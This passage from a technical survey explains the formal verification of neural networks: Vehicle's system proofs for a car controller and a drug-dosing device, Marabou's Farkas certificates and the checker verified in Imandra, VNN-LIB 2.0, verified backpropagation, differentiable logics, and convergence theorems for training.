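Specialised verifiers such as α-CROWN can prove more than the Lean programs described above, but nobody has proved a mature one correct. A proof assistant can still use their results, either by assuming the verifier's answer is right or by checking a certificate that the verifier produces with it.

### A car in a crosswind

Vehicle, the specification language from earlier sections, takes the first route. Daggitt and colleagues write a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the software around it and W is the physical world. To prove that the whole system has a safety property Φ, they look for a property ψ of the network alone and split the proof in two:

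ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

An automatic solver proves the first part, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant. The second proof doesn't need the network's weights because it covers every function f.

Their running example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is wrong by at most 0.25. At each step, the network N receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, however long it drives. The property ψ is:

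if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25.

Both numbers follow from the model. A car on the road is at most 3 from the centre, so a reading is at most 3.25. For the second number, let p be the current position and q the previous one. Without any change in wind or steering, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, p − q. Its next position is therefore

2p − q + N(s, r) + (change in wind speed).

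Replacing p by s and q by r introduces an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The change in wind adds at most 1, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre. The car starts at the centre with no wind and moves by at most 1 in the first step. After that, if two consecutive positions are on the road, the next one is too, so by induction the car stays on the road for the whole drive. Tools that analyse the network and the physics together usually cover only a limited number of steps.

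### The solver's part

The network doesn't receive metres. A function called `normalise` first scales each reading x to (x + 4)/8, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes 0 to 1. Vehicle translates ψ into the scaled units and negates it, because the solver Marabou searches for counterexamples. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, print the two resulting queries. With scaled readings x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and output y, Marabou looks for a case with

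16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

If it correctly reports that neither exists, ψ holds for the network as a function on real numbers.

An earlier article with the same main title, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), used a controller with more than 20,000 nodes. Marabou solved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Recent Coq formalisations at the time had worked with 10 or 20 nodes. The 2022 article calls a network of this size "complete overkill". The linear function r − 2s would be enough, since it makes N(s, r) + 2s − r exactly zero.

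### What the proof assistant receives

Vehicle then exports the property. In Coq, the essential lines are:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The network is an opaque function and the solver's answer is an axiom about it. `Print Assumptions` lists both for any theorem that depends on them. The export to Imandra works the same way.

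For Isabelle, Vehicle generates a locale:

```
locale WindCtrl =
  fixes controller :: "InputVector => OutputVector"
  assumes safe: "∀x. safeInput controller x --> safeOutput controller x"
```

Here the solver's answer is a hypothesis, not an axiom, so it cannot affect theorems outside the locale. Anyone who later proves the hypothesis for a concrete network can apply the locale's theorems to that network. A Coq section with a `Hypothesis`, as shown at the beginning, would have the same advantages.

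In Agda, the proof of `safe` is a macro that calls Vehicle. During verification, Vehicle saves the result with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Whenever Agda checks the proof, Vehicle recomputes the hash and compares it with the saved one. If someone has retrained the network, the proof fails. Otherwise Agda accepts it without rerunning Marabou, which matters because people recheck Agda files several times a minute.

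Daggitt and colleagues list this cache as available for Agda and Coq but not for Isabelle or Imandra. But the Coq file they print contains only an ordinary axiom and doesn't refer to the cache. The hash also doesn't protect the exported statement. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues warned that someone could edit the property in the Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change, because an Agda macro could not identify the file that called it.

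#### A missing pair of brackets

The exporter is also part of the trusted base. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported that they had proved Vehicle's translations for training and for Marabou sound in Agda, but had not formalised the export to proof assistants. The 2026 article adds a pen-and-paper proof for the export stage that decides whether each condition becomes a computed truth value or a proposition.

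The car files printed in the 2026 article contain a mistake that such a proof would not catch. In Agda and Imandra, `normalise` computes (x + 4)/8. The Coq version omits the brackets, so it computes x + 4/8, which is x + 0.5. The Coq axiom therefore describes a network whose input readings are shifted but not scaled.

This makes the axiom false for every network that passes Marabou's test. For example, when the network's two inputs are 0.1 and 0.9, the correct scaling interprets them as readings of −3.2 and 3.2, so the output must be within 1.25 of 9.6. The Coq definition interprets them as −0.4 and 0.4, so the output must be within 1.25 of 1.2, and no function can meet both requirements. Coq would still accept a safety proof for the car if the car model used the same faulty `normalise`, but the theorem would be about a car that scales its readings incorrectly.

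### When the solver is wrong

Suppose the export is right but Marabou misses a counterexample, perhaps because of rounding. The axiom is then false of the deployed network, but nothing in Coq identifies `controller` with that network. The axiom leads to no contradiction, because other functions satisfy it, such as r − 2s, adjusted for the scaling. The safety theorem is still valid for every function with the property, but it doesn't apply to the network in the car.

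The error is worse if someone also adds an axiom stating the real network's output on an input where it violates ψ, because the two axioms then contradict each other, as in the `net` example at the beginning.

A specification that no function can satisfy, such as the earlier one about a 7 and a 9 with overlapping ε-balls, leads immediately to a contradiction when assumed as an axiom. A correct solver never confirms such a specification, because the network would then be a function that satisfies it. So if the solver's confirmation is correct, the axiom is consistent. In Isabelle, an impossible specification would only make the locale's theorems vacuous.

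A false axiom about a constant can make Coq inconsistent, because the constant's value is defined in Coq. One of Vehicle's exports defines a constant `Ka` as 9/2 and then declares `0 < Ka` as an axiom. This axiom is true, but there is little reason to assume such facts when a short calculation in Coq could prove them.

### A drug-dosing device

The constant `Ka` comes from the proof about the vancomycin device mentioned earlier, which is the largest system proof in the 2026 article. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose of the antibiotic based on the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, however many doses the device gives. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose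 proof assistant.

The model gives the concentration at time t after a dose D as

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the blood volume. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), which is about 0.25 for the exported values of 4.5 and 3.5. Doses are 2 time units apart, so every earlier dose is already past its peak when the next one arrives. From then on, the old drug only declines. It is therefore enough that the network satisfies

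current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit.

The Coq proof derives the theorem from this condition by induction on the number of doses, using about 860 tactic calls. The peak time can be irrational, so Vehicle's specification uses rational bounds on the two exponentials, and CoqInterval proves these bounds correct.

The model simplifies the patient's body to a single container of blood with fixed absorption and elimination rates. The Coq version of the network takes only the concentration as input and holds the other four values fixed. The total counts only the device's own doses, so it omits any drug already in the blood, even though that drug influences the first dose. The property rules out only overdoses, so a network that always prescribed 0.0005 units would satisfy it.

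The two parts of the proof are inconsistent, at least as printed. To prove that a value is at most 30, the limit in the exported file, a solver has to search for values strictly above 30, and Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities. Daggitt and colleagues therefore adapted the properties they verified. In the exported file, the dose is always positive, and it is below 0.001 when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30. But at a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose pushes the concentration over the limit, so the exported axioms contradict the condition that the theorem needs. The excess is below 0.00005 and has no medical importance, but a complete Coq proof would need a small tolerance or a slightly lower limit on the starting concentration.

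### Should the weights be in the proof assistant?

Daggitt and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping the network outside the proof assistant. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, whereas earlier networks in Coq, Isabelle and Imandra used three and already had scaling problems. Training needs machine-learning libraries that proof assistants don't support, and the final network may run on custom chips. Tools built inside one proof assistant would be useless in the others, and machine-learning engineers are unlikely to work in any of them. Daggitt and colleagues also know of no practical system proof that needs to reason about a network's internals.

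People who put the weights inside the proof assistant have a different worry, that somebody will verify one version of a network and run another. TorchLean's shared graph addresses that worry and weakens the argument about training, but it doesn't remove the problem of scale. George and colleagues say they are still working on reimplementing the full search of α-CROWN and its successor β-CROWN in Lean.

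The argument from scale is convincing for image classifiers but weaker for controllers. According to the 2025 article on Vehicle, the largest network verified purely in a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons or a few thousand weights. The dosing network is not far beyond that, with 192 hidden neurons and about 9,000 weights. Certificates are a compromise, because the external verifier does the search and the proof assistant only has to check the certificate.

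### Farkas certificates

When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, since it covers infinitely many inputs. For linear constraints, a short list of numbers is enough. Take the two inequalities

x − 2y − 3 ≥ 0

−2x + 4y + 4 ≥ 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second cancels the variables and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no x and y satisfy both inequalities. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. A checker only has to confirm that they are not negative, compute the sum, and check that the result is false.

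By Farkas' lemma, a finite system of linear equations and inequalities, with each inequality requiring an expression to be at least 0, has no solution exactly when some linear combination of them reduces to the false claim that a negative constant is at least 0. The multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, while those for equations can have either sign. A checker needs only the easy direction of the lemma, that such a combination rules out a solution. The other direction ensures that every system without a solution has a certificate for the solver to find.

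Certificates are also quick to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a paper on solver design, gives the checking time as linear in the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) includes a proof that a system in d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers.

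### Marabou's proof tree

ReLU isn't linear, so a network needs more than one such certificate. Marabou gives each ReLU three variables: its input z, its output f and the difference a = f − z, which is never negative. The constraints are linear in each of the ReLU's two cases, off (z ≤ 0 and f = 0) and on (z ≥ 0 and a = 0).

Consider a network that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that x lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the output y stays below 1.5, Marabou would look for a case with y ≥ 1.5. The equations are

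x + a₁ − f₁ = 0

−x + a₂ − f₂ = 0

f₁ + f₂ − y = 0,

and f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂ all lie between 0 and 1. These linear constraints alone have a solution, x = 0 with both outputs equal to 1, although the real network outputs 0 there. Marabou therefore has to split the problem on a ReLU, say the first:

- If it is off, f₁ is 0. The third equation requires f₁ + f₂ − y to be 0, but it is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.
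- If it is on, a₁ is 0. Adding all three equations gives a₁ + a₂ − y = 0, but the left side is again at most −0.5.

The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf holds multipliers for the three equations, (0, 0, 1) in one and (1, 1, 1) in the other. The bounds on the variables supply the inequalities. A larger network may need many splits. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

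In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to produce these proofs and added a checker for them. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of rounding error as the solver.

### The checker verified in Imandra

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, which calculates with exact numbers and can both run programs and prove theorems about them. The checker goes through the tree from the top. At each split, it confirms that the split matches a ReLU in the query, updates the bounds for both cases and checks the two branches. At each leaf, it combines the constraints and confirms that the result is a negative constant.

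Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of values satisfies the query. They prove it by induction on the tree. For leaves, they use the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, whose proof takes nearly 200 lines including supporting lemmas. For splits, they prove that every solution of the original query satisfies one of the two cases, so if neither case has a solution, the query has none.

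They tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one about a robot controller with 32. They included only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and the checker accepted all of them:

| | Collision network | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs produced by Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
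| Average time for Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra takes about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as solving the query, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as Marabou's own checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and to linked lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow. They expect better data structures to reduce the checking time.

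Desmartin and colleagues ran their tests with one of Marabou's important optimisations switched off. This optimisation lets Marabou learn tighter bounds during the search. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, Marabou can infer that its input is too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a certificate for such a step combines Farkas multipliers with a separate rule about ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules in Imandra but have not proved them sound. Larger problems depend on this optimisation, so the tests give little evidence of how far the verified checker would scale.

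The theorem also starts from Marabou's query, not from the network file. Isac and colleagues explain that Marabou simplifies a problem before it starts recording a proof, so a mistake in that step would go unnoticed. The theorem doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network either. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) add in *Marabou 2.0* that proof production works with only some of the solver's features.

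The car and dosing proofs don't use the checker yet. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's proofs into Imandra and replace the assumption in the Isabelle locale with a checked proof about a concrete network.

### Other work on checking solvers

Komendantskaya calls the Imandra program the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The more recent *PICID* (2025) presents a translation of Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a proof format that general-purpose solvers use, so that checkers outside Marabou can read them. Marabou tests each list of multipliers before recording it. If rounding has made a list invalid, Marabou marks that branch for another, numerically stable solver, which can either repair the proof or expose a mistake.

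The rational-certificates paper specifies checkers for two kinds of certificate, one showing that constraints have no solution and one showing that they imply a further constraint. The checkers are exact, with no rounding, but unlike the Imandra checker, they have no machine-checked proof of correctness.

One can also verify part of the solver itself. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used Dafny to verify the part of the VERAPAK verifier that divides the set of inputs into smaller regions. They proved that it terminates and divides the regions correctly. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable subroutines that VERAPAK passes each region to, so an incorrect subroutine could still produce a wrong answer.

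### A precise query language

Both routes depend on the meaning of the query given to the solver. Many solvers read queries in VNN-LIB, the format of the annual verification competition. Roy and colleagues found that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers had adopted incompatible variants of it. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver answers the right question or that a tool such as Vehicle generates it. A query could involve only one network, with one input and one output. To get around this limit, people merged several network files into one, so the file they verified was not one that anyone deployed.

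In version 2.0, after a line with the version number, the first of the car's two queries could look like this:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The question is whether some input makes all the assertions true. The two sides of a comparison must have the same number type, so even a 16-bit and a 32-bit number can't be compared. With a type such as `float32`, the query is about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The type `real` instead explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program. Roy and colleagues chose this compromise because many existing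 solvers work with real numbers, and rejecting them all would have been impractical.

A query can now also include several networks, or the same network twice, so the standard format can express the confidence-based robustness property, which compares two runs of one network. Declaring that two networks are equal lets the solver reuse the bounds it finds for one on the other.

The Agda formalisation also covers the grammar and the typing rules. It leaves the meaning of the network file open, as a parameter that Roy and colleagues call a network theory. This theory must specify, among other things, which numbers each type contains, how comparisons and arithmetic work on them, and which function each network file computes. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of the ONNX file format since 2024, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

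Until someone supplies that semantics, a proof assistant can establish what a VNN-LIB query means for a given function, but not that a particular ONNX file computes that function. Roy and colleagues report that several solver teams have committed to VNN-LIB 2.0 and that there are proposals to add a standard certificate format. With such a format, one verified checker could serve many solvers, whereas the Imandra checker works only with Marabou.

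## What is proved about gradients, loss functions and convergence in training

The theorems discussed so far take a network's weights as given. Training finds the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. It computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers have formalised the gradient computation, several ways of building a loss from a specification, and convergence proofs for a few simple algorithms.

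### Backpropagation as a transposed derivative

If f is a differentiable function from n numbers to m numbers, changing its input x by a small vector v changes f(x) by about Jv, where J is the m-by-n matrix of partial derivatives at x. Backpropagation takes a vector s with one number per output and returns Jᵀs, which has one number per input. If f is a loss with a single output and s is 1, Jᵀs is the gradient.

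For a network with three layers, J is a product J₃J₂J₁, so

Jᵀs = J₁ᵀ(J₂ᵀ(J₃ᵀs)).

Starting from the innermost bracket, the computer only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is much cheaper than multiplying matrices together.

The worked network from the section on bounds has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5. Backpropagating the signal (1, −1) at the input (1, 0) gives the gradient of the lead y₁ − y₂. The last layer turns the signal into (2, 0), the ReLU layer leaves it unchanged because both ReLUs are active, and the first layer turns it into (2, −2). This matches the gradient computed directly from the lead, which is 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 near that point.

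### Certigrad

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) gave the first machine-checked proof about a system for training models. Their Lean program, Certigrad, trains models that make random choices as they run, such as variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a few random numbers and reconstruct the image from them.

The loss of such a model is an average over all possible random choices. Certigrad makes one set of choices and runs backpropagation on the result. The gradient from a single run is usually wrong, but the theorem guarantees that these gradients average out to the gradient of the average loss. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. In abbreviated notation:

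```
WellFormed g → GradsExist g θ →
IntegralsExist g θ → CanDiffUnderInts g θ →
  E[bprop g θ] = ∇ (fun θ => E[cost g θ]) θ
```

`WellFormed` requires, among other things, that the nodes of the graph g have distinct names. `GradsExist` requires certain nodes to be differentiable for every outcome of the random choices. The other two conditions require the integrals in the statement to exist and let the proof move a derivative inside an integral.

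These conditions exclude real failures. Suppose the cost is 1 when θ + ε is positive and 0 otherwise, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution. In almost every run, a tiny change in θ leaves the cost unchanged, so the sampled gradient is 0. But the average cost is the probability that ε exceeds −θ, which rises with θ.

Selsam and colleagues assumed that the real numbers, gradients and integrals exist and have their usual properties, instead of constructing them. For example, they assumed that the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients if both functions are differentiable. They also assumed the gradient rules for exp and log, and proved others from them, such as the rule for softplus, log(1 + eˣ).

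Some of their first axioms were false because they had deliberately left out integrability conditions to save work. After they corrected these axioms, the main theorem also needed `IntegralsExist` and `CanDiffUnderInts`, but the program did not have to change. They argue that a developer acting in good faith is very unlikely to exploit such a false axiom by accident.

The proof exposed two mistakes in a faster version of the program, which stores intermediate results. Selsam and colleagues also wrote a tactic that proves the theorem's four conditions for particular models, and used it to show that the theorem applies to an autoencoder for MNIST digits. Training that autoencoder took 7% longer per pass through the data than in TensorFlow. The theorem does not cover the floating-point numbers or the unverified matrix library, Eigen, used in these runs.

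### The general theorem in TorchLean

George and colleagues could build on Mathlib's definition of the derivative, so they did not have to assume the rules of calculus. They prove that for every well-typed graph G of real-valued operations,

backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s,

where ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph computes and D⟦G⟧(x) is its derivative at x. The theorem has one main hypothesis, `GraphFDerivCorrect`, which requires the derivative rule of every operation in the graph to be correct. Once someone has proved the rule for an operation, the theorem covers every graph that uses it.

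The proof first shows that backpropagation is the transpose of forward differentiation. If v is a change in the input, then

(forward change from v) · s = v · (backward signal from s).

Induction over the nodes proves this identity. If several later nodes use the same value, the algorithm adds the signals that come back from them, and the identity still holds because the dot product distributes over addition. A second stage of the proof shows that the forward change is the true derivative applied to v.

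George and colleagues describe the first stage as valid for any type of number with the required operations, including floating-point numbers. But for the identity to hold exactly, the numbers must also obey the laws of arithmetic, as the reals do. For a layer that multiplies by w, the identity is (wv)s = v(ws). In 32-bit arithmetic with w = v = 10³⁰ and s = 10⁻³⁰, the left side overflows to infinity and the right side is about 10³⁰.

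The coverage of individual operations is as follows:

| Derivative rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Proved at every point | Affine layers, convolution, tanh, sigmoid, softmax, layer normalisation, cross-entropy loss, unmasked attention |
| Proved under a side condition | ReLU (no input is 0), logarithm (inputs are positive), reciprocal (no input is 0), maximum (no ties) |
| Not proved | Pooling, full GPT-style networks, masked decoder blocks, GPU routines |

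Although ReLU has no derivative at 0, a program still has to return something there, and many return 0. This can give a wrong gradient even if the whole network is smooth. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

has slope 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both ReLUs contribute 0 and backpropagation returns 0. Exact zeros do occur in practice. Biases often start at zero, and a completely black image then gives every neuron in the first layer an input of 0.

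The theorem also covers only first derivatives. George and colleagues do not apply it again to the backward pass, because the backward pass of a ReLU network contains step functions, which are not differentiable.

### Turning a specification into a loss

Correct gradients help only if the loss rewards the right behaviour. To train a network for a property such as robustness, developers must express the property as a number. A differentiable logic does this by replacing "≤", "and" and "or" with formulas whose values rise as the property comes closer to being true. Training then adjusts the network to raise this value.

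Affeldt and colleagues formalise six such logics in Coq. Four of them (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product) are fuzzy logics, whose values range from 0 for false to 1 for true. In DL2, 0 means true and negative values measure the violation. In STL, negative values mean false and all other values mean true.

The next table gives formulas for five of them. As an example, it uses the requirement "a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1" with a = 3, first for b = 2 and then for b = 1.5. The fuzzy formula for "≤" is the version for positive numbers:

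| Logic | x ≤ y | p and q | Value at b = 2 | Value at b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(0, 1 − max(0, (x − y)/(x + y))) | min(p, q) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | as for Gödel | max(0, p + q − 1) | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Product | as for Gödel | pq | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| DL2 | −max(0, x − y) | p + q | −3 | −2.5 |
| STL (ν = 1) | y − x | weighted average, below | −1.70 | −1.66 |

For STL, let m be the lowest of the values a₁, …, aₙ, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. If m is negative, the value of the conjunction is

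Σ m e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ),

where ν is a positive parameter. A separate formula applies if m is positive.

#### Soundness

A fuzzy logic is sound if every formula with the value 1 is true and every formula with the value 0 is false. Łukasiewicz logic is not sound. It computes "p or q" as min(1, p + q) and gives the false statement 3 ≤ 1 the value 0.5, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" gets the value 1 even though it is false.

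Yager's logic generalises Łukasiewicz's and is also unsound. Several members of the team had missed this in an earlier pen-and-paper article, where they treated Yager's logic by analogy with the others. The team found the mistake when it tried to prove soundness in Coq.

Affeldt and colleagues proved soundness for STL without negation, because a formula and its negation can both count as true if every value of at least 0 does. For example, "3 = 3" has the value 0, so its negation has the value −0 = 0 and also counts as true. If true and false instead correspond to plus and minus infinity, the soundness theorem is vacuous, because no comparison reaches either value. Their DL2 result also excludes negation, which DL2 does not define for compound formulas.

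The formal language also has no universal quantifier. Robustness requires a condition to hold for every x in an ε-ball, but the soundness theorems cover that condition only for a single x, so a perfect score during training doesn't prove robustness.

#### Improving one part of a conjunction

Under Gödel logic, lowering b from 2 to 1.5 leaves the value at 0.5, so training does not reward the improvement. Shadow-lifting is the requirement that improving one part of a conjunction should improve the whole. Formally, when all parts have the same value p, the partial derivative of the conjunction with respect to each part must be positive.

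For a conjunction of n parts, Affeldt and colleagues prove in Coq that this derivative is pⁿ⁻¹ for product logic, 1 for DL2 and 1/n for STL. Their results in 2024 were:

| Logic | Sound | Shadow-lifting | "p and p" equals p | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | no | yes |
| Yager | no | no | no | yes |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | without negation | yes | no | yes |
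| STL | without negation | yes | yes | no |

Varnai and Dimarogonas had shown on paper that no logic can have a conjunction that is associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Let c(p, q) be a differentiable conjunction. If it is associative and idempotent, meaning c(p, p) = p, then c(p, c(p, q)) = c(p, q). Differentiating this with respect to q at q = p gives k² = k, where k is the partial derivative of c in its second argument at (p, p). Shadow-lifting requires k to be positive, so k = 1, and the partial derivative in the first argument is 1 for the same reason. But differentiating c(p, p) = p shows that the two partial derivatives add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1.

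The Coq definition of shadow-lifting considers only p > 0, but DL2 never produces positive values, and STL uses the formula above only when some value is negative. As printed, the lemmas about these two formulas therefore concern points where neither logic uses them. The same calculation works for negative p, so the conclusions are right, but the lemmas don't cover the failing requirements that training is supposed to repair.

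The definition also requires all parts to have equal values. This restriction cannot be dropped for STL, although Affeldt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it could be. In the example with a = 3, lowering b from 1 to 0 satisfies the second requirement by a wider margin, but the value of the conjunction falls from −1.66 to −1.72, so training could push b in the wrong direction.

The STL proof needed results from analysis that MathComp-Analysis lacked. When the values are equal, the derivative is a limit of the form 0/0, so Affeldt and colleagues added partial derivatives, Cauchy's mean value theorem and L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces such a quotient with the quotient of the derivatives. The published proof sketch covered only one of the two main cases and did not mention L'Hôpital's rule. The new analysis file accounts for 820 of the development's 4,281 lines.

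*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) extends this work. It proves that STL's conjunction approaches the minimum as ν grows, and so comes to resemble conjunction in Gödel logic. It also gives rules for deriving formulas in DL2 and in this limiting version of STL, and proves in Coq that the rules are sound. The negative results on shadow-lifting are still proved only on paper.

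### When training converges

The oldest convergence theorem for a neural network concerns the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x. Whenever it misclassifies an example x with label y, training replaces w with w + yx. Affeldt and colleagues credit Murphy, Gray and Stewart with proving the theorem in Coq in 2017.

The theorem requires linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. In the textbook version, a vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u · x) ≥ γ > 0 for every example, and no example is longer than R. Each correction raises u · w by at least γ and raises ‖w‖² by at most R². Starting from w = 0, after k corrections,

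kγ ≤ u · w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√k,

so k is at most R²/γ². If the data are not separable, the corrections never stop. The proof depends on a fixed u that is right for every example, and it has no direct counterpart for a network with hidden layers.

#### Value and policy iteration

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, proved in Coq that a classic method, value iteration, converges. It keeps a table V with one number per state and repeatedly updates it:

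Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of (reward + γVₙ(next state)).

The theorem assumes finitely many states, finitely many actions in each state, known rewards and transition probabilities, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the best stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

If two tables differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after an update. The tables therefore converge to a single limit by Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Boldo and colleagues had already proved in Coq. Vajjha and colleagues show that this limit is the table of the best policy. If no reward exceeds D in absolute value and the table starts at zero, the error after n updates is at most γⁿD/(1 − γ). For D = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is below 0.0003 after 100 updates.

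The example is a turtle on a 5-by-5 grid that moves in the opposite direction to its command a quarter of the time. A Coq proof shows that the grid meets the definition of a decision process, so the general theorems apply to it.

Policy iteration instead computes the value of the current policy and then switches to the action that looks best in each state. Vajjha and colleagues prove that no switch makes the policy worse. Since only finitely many policies exist, the values eventually stop improving. *CertRL* reports convergence to the best policy, but its summary of the Coq results mentions only the policy improvement theorem. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) also mentions only that theorem.

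Neither algorithm uses a neural network. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a network and learns from sampled experience, so an update is no longer guaranteed to bring two estimates closer together.

#### Learning from noisy steps

Training on random batches of data follows a noisy gradient. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) presents a Coq proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about noisy processes of the form

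Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Wₙ,

where Tₙ is the intended step and Wₙ is noise. In its standard form, the theorem assumes that:

- the noise averages zero, given everything that has happened so far;
- the expected values of Wₙ² have a finite sum;
- for some target θ, |Tₙ − θ| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|Xₙ − θ| − γₙ), where the numbers αₙ, βₙ and γₙ are not negative, αₙ tends to 0, the βₙ have a finite sum and the γₙ have an infinite one.

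Then Xₙ converges to θ with probability 1. The third condition allows small setbacks but requires enough total progress towards the target. An extended version, also proved in Coq, lets αₙ, βₙ and γₙ be random.

For example, the rule Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + (sample − Xₙ)/n, which estimates an average μ, satisfies the conditions if the samples are independent with finite variance, because the noise shrinks like 1/n and the sum of 1/n² is finite. With a constant step of 0.1 instead of 1/n, the noise does not shrink to zero and X keeps fluctuating around μ.

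The Coq theorem covers a single real number, but a network has many weights. The theorem also requires a single target that the intended steps approach from any starting point. A deep network usually has many equally good settings of its weights, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the function it computes.

#### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network stores patterns in its weights and recalls one by updating its neurons until they stop changing. Each neuron has a state xᵢ of +1 or −1 and takes the sign of

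hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ − θᵢ.

George and colleagues report that Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk formalised convergence for Hopfield networks in Lean in 2025. Cipollina and colleagues also proved ergodicity for Boltzmann machines, a random variant, which means roughly that the machines' long-run behaviour does not depend on where they start. George and colleagues added their own proof for Hopfield networks in TorchLean.

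The convergence theorem assumes symmetric weights, no connection from a neuron to itself, a fixed rule for hᵢ = 0, and updates to one neuron at a time. The proof uses the energy

E(x) = −½ xᵀWx + θᵀx.

Under these assumptions, flipping neuron i to match the sign of hᵢ lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. If a neuron keeps its state when hᵢ = 0, every flip lowers the energy. Since a network with n neurons has only 2ⁿ states, the flips must end. For the network to reach a stable state, the updates must also keep returning to every neuron. The informal statement in the TorchLean article omits this condition.

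The theorem can fail if all the neurons update at once. For example, if two neurons are joined by a weight of 1, with zero thresholds and states +1 and −1, each takes the other's state at every step, so they swap states forever. Even when the theorem applies, it describes how a network with fixed weights recalls a pattern, not how training finds those weights.

### From training to robustness

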